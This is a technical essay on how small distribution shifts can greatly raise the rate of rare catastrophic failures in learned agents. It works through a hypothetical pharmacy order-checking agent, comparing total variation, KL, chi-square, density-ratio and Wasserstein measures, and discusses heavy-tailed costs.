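# Small Distribution Shifts and Rare Failures in Learned Agents

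## What counts as a small shift and what counts as a failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a machine-learning system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Most research on it concerns average performance, such as how many more mistakes an image classifier trained on daylight photographs makes at night. Rare failures need separate treatment because they can become much more common with little effect on the average. A system's failure rate can rise from one in a million inputs during testing to one in a thousand after a change in its inputs that is tiny by some standard measures, while its average score stays above 99%. How much that matters depends on how much harm a single failure does, how one measures the change, and whether anything pushes the inputs towards those that cause failures.

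A learned agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is a rule it learned in training. The reference distribution, P, is the distribution of situations on which developers trained or tested the agent. If the agent encounters a different distribution in use, that is the shifted distribution, Q. A situation may be a single input or a whole episode of many steps. The failure region is the set of situations in which the agent fails. The failure rate, written p under P and q under Q, is the probability that a situation falls in that region. A cost is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, and it is bounded if it has a largest possible value.

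### An agent that checks pharmacy orders

A hypothetical pharmacy handles 10,000 orders a day, and an agent checks each one. The agent reads the drug, the dose, and the patient's diagnoses and other medicines, then either approves the order or sends it to a human pharmacist. Under P, it dangerously approves one order in a million (p = 0.000001), or one every hundred days on average.

Suppose the orders the agent gets wrong all involve methotrexate. People with arthritis take this drug once a week, while some cancer treatments call for doses on several days running. The agent has learned to associate daily doses with a cancer diagnosis, so it approves mistaken daily orders for arthritis patients who once had cancer. These orders make up the failure region, and a run of such doses can kill the patient.

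Before deploying the agent, the pharmacy tests it on n independent orders from P, and a panel of pharmacists finds no dangerous approvals. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a test of 10,000 orders has a 99% chance of being clean, so a clean result is almost no evidence about whether p is one in a million or zero. Even a test of a million orders would be clean 37% of the time. By the rule of three, n clean samples give a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n, so the panel would need about three million orders without a failure to conclude that p is no higher than one in a million. The 10,000 clean orders support a bound of three in ten thousand, which is 300 times the real rate.

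In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs come from a formally specified distribution and the property is too rare for random sampling to find. Sampling also relies on the draws being independent, and they may not be. Orders from one ward on one afternoon resemble each other, so 10,000 of them may carry much less information than 10,000 independent draws.

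A failure rate of one in a million can be too high even without any distribution shift. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query language models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At the pharmacy agent's failure rate, a billion queries a day would produce a thousand failures a day. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on keeping AI systems from acting against human intentions, makes a related point in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. A system usually spends far more time in use than in training, so a constant probability of failure can be low enough to stay hidden during training but high enough to produce a failure eventually.

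A much larger test would give a precise estimate of p but not of q. Estimating q requires knowing something about how Q differs from P and where the failure region lies.

### Three meanings of a large drop

Now the pharmacy signs a contract with a clinic that treats arthritis in cancer survivors. The clinic's order form fills in "daily" by default. The clinic's orders make up about one in a thousand of the pharmacy's total, and nearly all fall in the failure region, so q = 0.001. We assume that one dangerous approval causes $2 million in harm.

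| | Under P | Under Q | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of orders handled without a dangerous approval | 99.9999% | 99.9% | down 0.0999 percentage points |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times higher |
| Expected cost per order | $2 | $2,000 | up $1,998 |

The agent's success rate fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so someone who reports only that rate can truthfully call the agent robust. But dangerous approvals went from one every hundred days to ten a day, and if the agent saves the pharmacy $5 of a pharmacist's time per order, it has gone from a modest benefit to doing far more harm than good. "A large drop in performance" could mean a large fall in the success rate, a large multiplication of the failure rate, or a large rise in expected cost, and only the last two happened here.

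The failure rate can also be a poor measure of harm. If the only mistake were sending a safe order to a pharmacist, which wastes $5 of time, a thousandfold increase in the failure rate would raise the expected cost per order from 0.0005 cents to 0.5 cents. Conversely, the failure rate could stay at one in a million while the typical mistake changed from a dose that causes nausea to one that kills.

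If every failure costs C and every other outcome costs nothing, the shift raises the expected cost from pC to qC, an increase of (q − p)C. In the example, the increase is about a thousandth of C, which is small as a fraction of the worst possible outcome but enormous compared with what the pharmacy earns on an order. That fraction is defined only if the cost has an upper bound. Without one, even a small change in probabilities can change the expected cost by an arbitrarily large amount.

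### Reweighting orders and moving them

The new clinic's orders were already possible under P, and the contract only made them more frequent. A shift of this kind is a reweighting. It is naturally described by the density ratio, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely a situation x is under Q than under P. If the contract makes all the failing orders more frequent by the same factor, their density ratio is 1,000, and every other order has a ratio just under one.

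A software update could cause the same harm in a different way. Suppose it drops the dates from patients' diagnoses, so that a cancer cured ten years ago looks like a current one. The mix of patients and prescriptions stays the same, but each record has moved a short distance, and some records that the agent used to stop now look like ones it approves. If P contained no undated records, the new records had probability zero under P, so their density ratio is infinite.

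If the failure region has probability exactly zero under P, reweighting inputs cannot make failures possible, but moving inputs can. Whether a shift counts as reweighting also depends on how we describe the inputs. Almost every medication order is unique as raw text, so nearly any change adds something new. If we describe orders only by drug, dose and diagnosis, the same change may only alter how often existing combinations occur.

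### Five measures of the size of a shift

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of decision-making under uncertain probabilities, gives general definitions of four of the five measures below. The versions here are for situations that one can list. The numbers are for a shift that raises the probability of a dangerous approval from 0.000001 to 0.001, with each order classified only by whether it results in a dangerous approval.

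**Total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

For the two outcomes, the total variation distance is 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999. Kuhn and his co-authors relate this distance to a model from the statistician Peter Huber, in which a fraction r of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating source. The distance is then at most r. If one order in a thousand comes from a new clinic, the distance is at most 0.001, whatever the clinic sends.

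**A cap on the density ratio** requires, for some number M,

Q(x) ≤ M · P(x) for every situation x

In the example, M must be at least 1,000. Capping M at 2 would have limited the failure rate to two in a million, but the shift could still be large in total variation. If half of the pharmacy's orders disappeared and the rest kept their relative proportions, total variation would be 0.5, yet no remaining order would be more than twice as likely as before.

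**KL divergence** averages the logarithm of the density ratio under Q:

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(x) log w(x)

This comes to 0.001 × log(1,000) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.999999), or about 0.0059 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The logarithm reduces the factor of 1,000 to 6.9, and taking the average multiplies that by 0.001. With the arguments reversed, KL(P, Q) is only 0.00099 nats.

**Chi-square divergence** averages the squared difference between the density ratio and one, this time under P:

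χ²(Q, P) = Σ P(x) (w(x) − 1)²

The failing outcome contributes 0.000001 × 999², and the total is about 0.998. Squaring preserves much more of the thousandfold increase than the logarithm does.

**Wasserstein distance** needs a distance d(x, y) between situations. It is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn P into Q:

W(P, Q) = min over plans γ of Σ γ(x, y) d(x, y)

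Here γ(x, y) is the amount of probability a plan moves from x to y. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping one pile of sand into another with the least work. If a safe order and a failing one differ by one unit, say one field on the form, the distance between the distributions is 0.000999 units.

A second case helps in reading these values. Let an agent that fails half the time get worse by the same 0.000999.

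| Measure | Failure rate from 0.000001 to 0.001 | Failure rate from 0.5 to 0.500999 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| Largest density ratio | 1,000 | 1.002 |
| KL divergence | 0.0059 nats | 0.000002 nats |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.998 | 0.000004 |
| Wasserstein, outcomes one unit apart | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |

Total variation and Wasserstein distance each have the same value in both columns. The other three measures distinguish a thousandfold rise from a negligible one, and chi-square divergence does so much more sharply than KL divergence.

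The ranking changes when the inputs move. Suppose the pharmacy has always recorded patients' weights in whole kilograms, and a new scale reads 0.001 kilograms too high, so 70 becomes 70.001. No new record matches any old one. Total variation is therefore 1, its maximum, and KL and chi-square divergence are infinite, as they are whenever Q gives any probability to something impossible under P. But the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001 kilograms.

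Whether a shift is small depends on how it is measured. In a worst-case analysis, researchers choose a measure and a radius, which limits how far Q may be from P, then look for the highest failure rate or expected loss within that radius.

### Where the concern comes from

This kind of worst-case analysis has a long history outside AI. Distributionally robust optimisation means choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in a set. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Huber developed his contamination model in the 1960s to keep outliers from distorting statistical estimates. Engineers in robust control designed systems that keep performing when their parameters vary, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later adapted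 those techniques to economic policy.

Distributionally robust optimisation still compares decisions by an average, though a pessimistic one. In 2016 Paul Christiano considered outcomes too bad to accept even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each recorded as a transcript of observations and actions. During training, an oracle, perhaps a human reviewer, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, even if the episode never happened. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle. Christiano scored a learning method by its probability of catastrophe and by the reward it earns if no catastrophe occurs.

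He counted a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and could fairly be expected to handle the observations it received. Some such restriction is necessary because an unrestricted environment can produce a disaster whatever the agent does. Two years later he concluded more generally that where a failure can quickly cause irreversible damage, good average performance on the training distribution is not enough, and a system must also avoid failing too badly on new distributions or with small probability.

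Christiano also described the opposite, low-stakes setting, in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value, k the number of decisions made before the developers can retrain on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the agent to fall short of what a well-behaved model would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. This bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. When it is, a shift does limited harm, because the developers can retrain the agent before its bad decisions add up to a large loss.

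The pharmacy's agent handles 70,000 orders between weekly updates. If it begins needlessly referring one safe order in every thousand orders, the pharmacists have 70 extra orders to check before the next update. Approving dangerous orders at the same rate would allow 70 potential poisonings in that week, which makes the setting high-stakes because retraining comes too late. Christiano's mathematical guarantee for the low-stakes case covers only convex problems, which excludes neural networks. He expected neural networks to behave similarly but had no proof. He also warned that thousands of small steps that people fail to understand could seriously harm a society.

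The threshold for high stakes is partly a matter of judgement. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. It considers a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic, which is nearly the reverse of Christiano's example.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since made the link between rare failures and shift explicit. Wu and Hilton say their work is motivated by worst-case behaviour, which distribution shift can make much more likely. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton said the main reason to care about probabilities below one in a billion is that they could increase under shift. By then the Center had reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a neural network's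 outputs.

An audience member asked Hilton why, if distribution shift is the concern, the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be representative of the probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that all adversarial training has this problem, because it always requires coming up with plausible situations to train against, but he was not sure this was a good answer. The Alignment Research Center had already conceded that estimates on a fixed distribution might be highly uninformative about what happens in practice.

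The objection seems right about p alone. A second pharmacy agent could have the same failure rate of one in a million, but with failures that all involve a drug the new clinic never prescribes. The contract that multiplies the first agent's failures by a thousand would slightly lower the second agent's failure rate. A small p does limit q if the density ratio is capped at M, because q is then at most M times p. Without that cap, someone has to find out where the failure region is and what would send more orders into it.

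## How reweighting multiplies the rate of a rare failure

Suppose an adversary wants the agent to make as many dangerous approvals as possible and knows exactly which orders it gets wrong. The adversary can change how often the pharmacy receives each kind of order but can't add new kinds, and the loss from a failure is bounded. How high can the adversary push the failure rate q while keeping Q within a given radius of P? The answers are upper limits, because real shifts seldom concentrate so heavily on the failures.

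### Two factors are enough

The adversary chooses a new frequency for every order. Its best plan multiplies the frequency of every failing order by q/p and the frequency of every safe order by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Boosting some failing orders more than others would use more of the radius without producing more failures.

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, prove this for a broad class of measures called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average, under P, of a convex function f of the density ratio, with f(1) = 0:

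D(Q, P) = Σ P(x) f(w(x))

Choosing f(w) = w ln w gives KL divergence, (w − 1)² gives chi-square divergence, and |w − 1|/2 gives total variation. Total variation falls outside their theorem, but the two-factor plan is also optimal there. They wanted to know how likely an insurance claim is to exceed some very large sum when the fitted model is slightly wrong, and their argument works for any rare event. For a failure region of probability p and a radius r, the largest possible q solves

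p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r

### The four worst cases

For total variation, the definition gives the answer directly. No event can gain more than d in probability, and the adversary achieves that gain by taking d from the safe orders and giving it to the failing ones:

q = p + d

If no density ratio may exceed 1/a, where a is a number between 0 and 1, the adversary multiplies every failing order by the maximum:

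q = p/a

With chi-square divergence, the left side of the general equation simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to r and solving for q gives

q = p + √(r p(1 − p))

KL divergence leaves an equation that has no simple closed solution, although a computer solves it instantly:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r

All four formulas cap q at 1. The table applies them to the pharmacy, with 10,000 orders a day and $2 million in harm for each dangerous approval. The last column repeats the calculation for an agent whose failures are a million times rarer.

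| Measure and radius | Worst q from p = 10⁻⁶ | Dangerous approvals | Expected cost per order | Worst q from p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.000001 | one every 100 days | $2 | 10⁻¹² |
| Total variation, 0.01 | 0.010001 | 100 a day | $20,002 | 0.010000 |
| KL divergence, 0.01 nats | 0.001572 | 16 a day | $3,144 | 0.000524 |
| Chi-square divergence, 0.01 | 0.000101 | 1 a day | $202 | 0.0000001 |
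| Density ratio at most 1.01 | 0.00000101 | one every 99 days | $2.02 | 1.01 × 10⁻¹² |

We can check the KL entry by putting q = 0.001572 into the equation. The first term is 0.001572 × ln(1,572), or 0.01157, and the second is −0.00157, so their sum is 0.01.

A radius of 0.01 allows a different amount of shift in each row. For an agent that fails half the time, the same radii allow failure rates of 0.51 under total variation, 0.571 under KL divergence, 0.55 under chi-square divergence and 0.505 under the cap. Total variation is therefore stricter than KL divergence for common failures and much looser for rare ones. Someone who chose a radius based on ordinary, frequent mistakes would learn little about how well it protects against dangerous approvals.

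### Why the measures disagree about rare events

The differences come from how much of the radius the adversary uses to put probability on an event that is rare under P. If the adversary gives the failing orders a total probability q at density ratio w, those orders contribute q × f(w)/w to the divergence. For total variation, f(w)/w never exceeds one half. For KL divergence it is ln w, which grows very slowly but without limit. For chi-square divergence it is close to w. Under a cap on w, the failing orders use none of the radius, but the adversary cannot raise w past the cap.

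These growth rates explain the last column of the table. When p falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the worst case under total variation barely changes. Under chi-square divergence it falls about a thousandfold, the square root of a million, and under the cap it falls a millionfold. Under KL divergence it falls only threefold, from about 1.6 in 1,000 to about 5 in 10,000. A developer who made the agent's mistakes a million times rarer would reduce the KL worst case from sixteen dangerous approvals a day to five.

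*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) shows that the KL worst case approaches r/ln(1/p) as p approaches zero with the radius fixed. The most extreme shift, in which every order fails, shows where the logarithm comes from. The adversary makes this shift by conditioning P on the failure region, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes that conditioning on an event of probability p produces a divergence of −ln p. That is only 13.8 nats when p is one in a million, and 27.6 nats when p is one in a trillion. The chi-square divergence when p is one in a million is 999,999.

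The adversary can also draw a fraction ε of orders from this failures-only distribution and the rest from P. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence from P is at most ε ln(1/p). Setting ε to r/ln(1/p) keeps the mixture within the radius and gives a failure rate of at least ε, so the adversary can always achieve at least the rate given by the limiting formula.

An upper bound comes from a formula in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues. For a cost c and any positive number λ, the worst expected cost within a KL radius r is at most

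λr + λ ln E_P[e^(c/λ)]

where E_P is the average under P. To study the failure rate, let c be 1 for a failing order and 0 for a safe one. If r is larger than p, choosing λ = 1/ln(r/p) gives a simple bound, and together with the mixture argument it traps q on both sides:

r/ln(1/p) ≤ q ≤ 2r/ln(r/p)

For the pharmacy, this puts q between 0.0007 and 0.0022, and the true value is 0.0016. The limiting formula gives less than half the true value even when p is one in a million, because it uses ln(1/p), which is 13.8, where the exact equation has ln(q/p), which is 7.4 here. The formula is a good guide to how slowly q falls as p shrinks, but it is too inaccurate for calculating q itself.

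KL divergence is at one end of the Cressie–Read family of divergences, each of which has an order k. KL divergence has order 1, and chi-square divergence, up to a factor of one half, has order 2. For a fixed order k above 1, the general equation implies that the worst q shrinks roughly in proportion to p^(1 − 1/k), so a millionfold drop in p reduces the worst q a thousandfold at order 2 and ten thousandfold at order 3. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* concludes that KL divergence allows far more amplification of rare events than any fixed higher order.

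Some divergence measures allow even larger increases in the failure rate. Birghila and colleagues show that if f(w)/w has a finite limit, the worst-case probability of an event approaches a positive limit as its probability under P goes to zero. Their examples include the Jensen–Shannon divergence and triangular discrimination. KL divergence with its arguments reversed behaves the same way. Limiting KL(P, Q) to 0.01 nats, instead of KL(Q, P), allows a failure rate of about 1 in 100, roughly six times the figure in the table, so a reported KL bound is ambiguous unless its direction is given.

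The worst case can also be too pessimistic. To turn a rate of one in a trillion into 5 in 10,000, the failing orders have to become about 500 million times more frequent, which seems unlikely in a pharmacy's business. But ordinary changes can cause smaller increases. The contract with the arthritis clinic raised the failure rate a thousandfold with a KL divergence of 0.0059 nats, well inside the radius in the table. Its chi-square divergence was 0.998, about a hundred times the table's chi-square radius of 0.01. That radius would have given the pharmacy a bound of one dangerous approval a day, but the bound would have been useless because the real shift was outside the radius.

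*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has a related result about forecasting the worst outcome to expect in N runs of a deployed agent. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, one run in a million has a loss above 13.8. Adding 23.8 to the losses of two runs in a million raises the one-in-a-million loss to at least 23.8 and makes losses above 23.8 more than 40,000 times as frequent. Yet by the paper's bounds, the KL divergence between the two distributions is below 0.00004 nats and the Wasserstein distance is below 0.00005. The same method can raise the one-in-N loss by any amount while keeping both distances under any positive limit, provided N is large enough. This doesn't show that every forecast must fail at a particular N, and a sufficiently pessimistic forecaster would still be safe.

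### When some failures are worse than others

So far every failure has had the same cost, but the pharmacy's agent might also approve a dose, one time in 10,000, that makes the patient ill enough to need $10,000 of care. These illnesses add $1 to the expected cost of an order, and the poisonings add $2, for a total of $3. An adversary who wants to raise the expected cost now has to decide how to divide the shift between the two kinds of mistake.

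At the optimum, a little more probability on any order must bring the same gain for the amount of radius it uses. The gain is the cost c(x), and the radius it uses depends on the slope of f. For KL divergence the slope contains ln w, so the logarithm of the density ratio has to be a linear function of cost, and the density ratio itself is exponential in cost:

w(x) = e^(θc(x)) / E_P[e^(θc)]

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The number θ is zero when the radius is zero and increases as the radius increases. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) gives a proof, and *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) obtains the same exponential form for the worst scenarios for a financial portfolio.

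For chi-square divergence the slope of f is linear in w, and so the density ratio is linear in cost. A probability cannot be negative, so the line stops at zero:

w(x) = max(0, c(x) − η) / E_P[max(0, c − η)]

Orders with a loss below the cutoff η get zero weight. At small radii η is negative, so every order keeps some weight. In the pharmacy example, the radius would have to exceed 400,000 before the harmless orders got zero weight.

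A cap on the density ratio has no such gradation. The adversary sorts the orders by cost, gives the costliest ones the maximum ratio 1/a until the total probability reaches one, and drops the rest. The surviving orders are the worst share a of the original distribution. Their average cost is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which people in finance use to summarise the bad end of a range of losses. It can be written as

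CVaR(a) = min over η of η + E_P[max(0, c − η)]/a

The worst thousandth of the pharmacy's orders cost $3,000 each on average, a thousand times the expected cost of $3. The worst hundred-thousandth, which contains all the poisonings and some of the $10,000 mistakes, cost an average of $209,000 each.

| Measure and radius | Density ratio of harmless orders | Density ratio of $10,000 mistakes | Density ratio of $2 million mistakes | Worst expected cost per order |
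|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, 0.01 nats | 0.998 | 1.04 | 1,572 | $3,145 |
| Chi-square divergence, 0.01 | 0.99985 | 1.50 | 101 | $203 |
| Density ratio at most 1.01 | 1.01 for 99%, 0 for the rest | 1.01 | 1.01 | $3.03 |
| Density ratio at most 1,000 | 1,000 for 0.09%, 0 for the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | $3,000 |

Under KL divergence, the adversary puts almost the whole shift into the poisonings, and the $10,000 mistakes become only 4% more frequent. The chi-square adversary makes the $10,000 mistakes 50% more frequent, because raising the density ratio of the poisonings any further would use up the radius too quickly. A cap reweights both kinds of mistake equally in this example.

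Total variation concentrates the shift even more. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst distribution moves probability d from the cheapest outcomes to the costliest one available. For d = 0.01, this brings the expected cost to about $20,003 an order. If the adversary may only reweight, the costliest outcome must be possible under P. If the adversary may also add outcomes, it can be an order that P never contained, and the worst case may be higher.

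Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put several of these measures into one formula. For the Cressie–Read divergence of order k, the worst expected loss is the smallest value, over all cutoffs η, of

η + (1 + k(k − 1)r)^(1/k) × E_P[max(0, loss − η)^m]^(1/m), where m = k/(k − 1)

Only losses above the cutoff count, so protecting a model against a reweighting means improving its performance on its worst inputs. At k = 2 the formula averages the squares of the excess losses, and as k goes to infinity it approaches CVaR. The formula's chi-square divergence includes a factor of one half, so a radius of 0.01 in its units is 0.02 in the units used here. The formula is also the starting point for training on the reweighted distribution.

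An adversary rarely knows the true cost of every order but may have a score that roughly tracks it. Tilting by a score s instead of the cost gives

q = p × E_P[e^(θs), given a failure] / E_P[e^(θs)]

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses such a tilt to search for failures of safety-critical systems, and proves that it raises the failure probability exactly when failures score higher than non-failures. Even a crude score can raise the failure rate a lot. Suppose 5% of the pharmacy's orders are for patients with a history of cancer, and all the failing orders are among them. An adversary who knows only which patients have had cancer can multiply the failure rate by up to twenty. The rate can't go higher because once every order is for such a patient, the score can't distinguish dangerous orders from safe ones.

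### When small-radius approximations fail

Finding the exact worst case can be hard when the cost comes from a complicated simulation. Lam worked on cases such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, where the assumed distribution of arrivals is slightly wrong. For a single random input and a small KL radius r, the worst expected cost is

mean + √(2r × variance) + (r/3) × (third central moment)/variance + smaller terms

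All the quantities on the right are properties of P, so someone who has simulated or tested a system under P can estimate its sensitivity to every small reweighting without searching for the worst one. Kuhn and colleagues report that the first two terms are exact at any radius if the cost is a linear function of normally distributed inputs.

The cost of a rare failure is very far from normally distributed. If a failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the first two terms are p + √(2rp(1 − p)). For the pharmacy, with r = 0.01, these terms add up to 0.000142, but the true worst case is 0.001572, eleven times higher. Adding the third term, which is close to r/3, raises the estimate to 0.0035, which is too high.

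The approximation fails because it replaces the exponential tilt with a linear one. That is reasonable when the tilt is small, but the size of the tilt depends on √(2r/p), which is small only if r is much smaller than p. The next table gives the worst failure rate as a multiple of p, for p equal to one in a million.

| r divided by p | True worst case | First two terms | With the third term |
|---|---|---|---|
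| 0.01 | 1.145 | 1.141 | 1.145 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.41 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 37.7 | 15.1 | 48.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,572 | 142 | 3,476 |

When the radius equals the failure rate, the true multiple is e, and the first two terms of Lam's expansion are only 11% too low. But for an agent that fails once in a million orders, that radius is only a millionth of a nat. Lam's theorem covers any bounded cost but applies only when the radius is sufficiently small. The approximation can mislead anyone who forgets that how small the radius must be depends on how rare the failure is.

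This approximation can give the same result for two agents whose true worst cases differ widely. Counting only the poisonings, the original pharmacy agent's cost has a standard deviation of $2,000 an order. Another agent that makes a $20,100 mistake in one order out of a hundred has the same standard deviation. For a KL radius of 0.01, the square-root term gives an increase of $283 an order for both. The true worst-case increase is about $3,140 for the pharmacy agent and about $340 for the other agent.

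Estimating the variance from a test can make the formula misleading. A test of 10,000 orders would probably contain no dangerous approvals, so the sample variance would be zero, and the formula would imply that no small shift could do any harm. A valid bound based on such a test must allow for failures that the test did not find.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, calculate the first-order effect under other measures. They call it worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst expected cost rises as the radius grows from zero. For total variation as defined here, it is the difference between the highest and lowest possible costs (they define the distance to be twice as large, so they get half that difference). For a density ratio capped at 1 + ε, it is the difference between the mean and the lowest cost. For smooth measures such as KL and chi-square divergence,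 the worst expected cost grows with the square root of the radius, so the ordinary rate is infinite at zero. They instead divide the increase in cost by the square root of the radius and get a multiple of the standard deviation.

For the original pharmacy agent, the total variation sensitivity is $2 million and the cap sensitivity is $2. An agent that wasted $4 of a pharmacist's time on every second order would also have a cap sensitivity of $2, although it could never poison anyone. Gotoh and colleagues warn that optimising against such a cap mainly controls the low-cost side of the distribution and may even lengthen the high-cost side, which makes it a poor choice where losses can be large. The pharmacy would do better with a measure that at least distinguishes these two agents.

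### What a bounded cost rules out

None of these multiplications can produce a large absolute drop from a small total variation distance. If every cost lies between 0 and C, then

|expected cost under Q − expected cost under P| ≤ C × TV(P, Q)

A shift of 0.01 in total variation can therefore lower a success rate by at most one percentage point, however rare the failures were and however cleverly the adversary chose them. Small radii in the other measures imply a similar limit, because each restricts total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(r/2) for a KL radius r. A KL radius of 0.01 nats allows a fall of at most 7.1 percentage points, and the agent that fails half the time comes very close to that limit.

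The bound gives little reassurance when C is as large as the pharmacy's $2 million, and none if the cost has no upper limit.

The size of a shift also depends on what counts as one situation. The contract with the arthritis clinic changes the distribution of single orders by only 0.000999 in total variation. But over a day of 10,000 independent orders, the chance of at least one dangerous approval rises from 1% to more than 99.99%. If the pharmacy judges the agent by the day and counts any day with a dangerous approval as a failure, the shift is therefore close to the largest possible.

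## Unbounded costs and policies trained on a flawed reward

The pharmacy's $2 million loss per dangerous approval was an assumption. A real poisoning might lead to a lawsuit or close the pharmacy, and nobody can name the largest possible loss. If losses have no upper limit, the total variation bound on expected cost no longer applies. An adversary who can only reweight orders may then be able to raise the expected cost without limit, even within a tiny KL radius. Whether this is possible depends on how quickly large costs become rare under P.

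### A cost with a heavy tail

A cost is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the cost c of an order, in dollars, follows the Pareto distribution

P(c > t) = 1/t², for t of 1 or more

The expected cost is $2 an order, as it was before. One order in a trillion costs more than $1 million, and such orders cost $2 million on average. The adversary makes them one in 10,000 and makes all other orders very slightly less frequent. The KL divergence is

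0.0001 × ln(0.0001/10⁻¹²) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999) ≈ 0.0017 nats

and the expected cost becomes 0.0001 × $2,000,000 + 0.9999 × $2, or about $202. The contract with the arthritis clinic had a KL divergence more than three times as large.

The adversary can do better still by using even rarer orders.

| Orders made more frequent | Their probability under P | Their probability under Q | KL divergence | Expected cost per order |
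|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 nats | $202 |
| Above $1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000024 nats | $202 |
| Above $1 trillion | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00004 nats | $2,000,002 |

The adversary can add M dollars to the expected cost by raising the probability of orders that cost more than t to at most about M/t. This uses roughly (M/t) × ln(1/P(c > t)) of the KL radius. For a heavy-tailed cost, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the amount used falls towards zero as t increases.

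With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so moving probability further into the tail does not reduce the divergence needed to raise the mean. If the cost is exponential with mean $2, the worst distribution in a KL ball around P is also exponential, with a larger mean m, and its divergence from P is m/2 − 1 − ln(m/2). Raising the mean to $202 takes 95 nats. A radius of 0.0017 nats allows a mean of only $2.12, and the increase shrinks to zero as the radius does.

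Chi-square divergence can control some heavy-tailed costs too. The change in expected cost equals the average, under P, of (w − 1)(c − mean), where w is the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

rise in expected cost ≤ √(chi-square divergence × variance of the cost under P)

If the variance is finite, the rise shrinks to zero as the radius does. The Pareto cost above has infinite variance, so the inequality doesn't bound its rise. It does bound the rise for a Pareto cost with P(c > t) = 1/t³, which has a mean of $1.50 and a variance of 0.75.

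| Cost under P | Mean under P | Highest mean, KL radius 0.01 | Highest mean, chi-square radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $2.00 | $2.30 | $2.20 |
| Pareto, 1/t³ | $1.50 | no limit | $1.59 |
| Pareto, 1/t² | $2.00 | no limit | no limit |

The last entry is a technicality, because to add $200 to the expected cost within that chi-square radius, the adversary would need orders whose cost in dollars has more than 800,000 digits.

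A bound on total variation does not limit the expected cost, even when the tail is light, because an adversary can give one order in 10,000 an arbitrarily high cost for the same distance of 0.0001. With Wasserstein distance, measured in dollars of cost, the expected cost can rise by no more than the radius, but extreme losses can still become far more likely. Birghila and colleagues show that, for heavy-tailed costs with a finite mean, the highest possible probability of a loss above x approaches the radius divided by x as x grows, however quickly P's tail falls. With the 1/t³ cost and a radius of one cent, the probability of a loss above $1 million could rise from one order in 10¹⁸ to about one in 100 million.

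### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves that even the smallest KL ball around a heavy-tailed model contains distributions with an infinite mean. We can build one for the pharmacy from the distribution Q with Pr(c > t) = 1/t, which has an infinite mean but a KL divergence of only 0.31 nats from P, the 1/t² distribution. If 1% of orders come from Q and the rest from P, the mean is still infinite and the divergence from P is at most 0.0031 nats. Shrinking the 1% brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the mean stays infinite.

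Kruse and colleagues consider this worst case too pessimistic unless one accepts that the true expected loss may be infinite. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), who study rare surges in losses and extreme winds in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, similarly call such worst-case analyses neither useful nor interesting. They also show that light tails give only partial protection, because the distributions in a small KL ball around an exponential model all have finite means but some have infinite variance.

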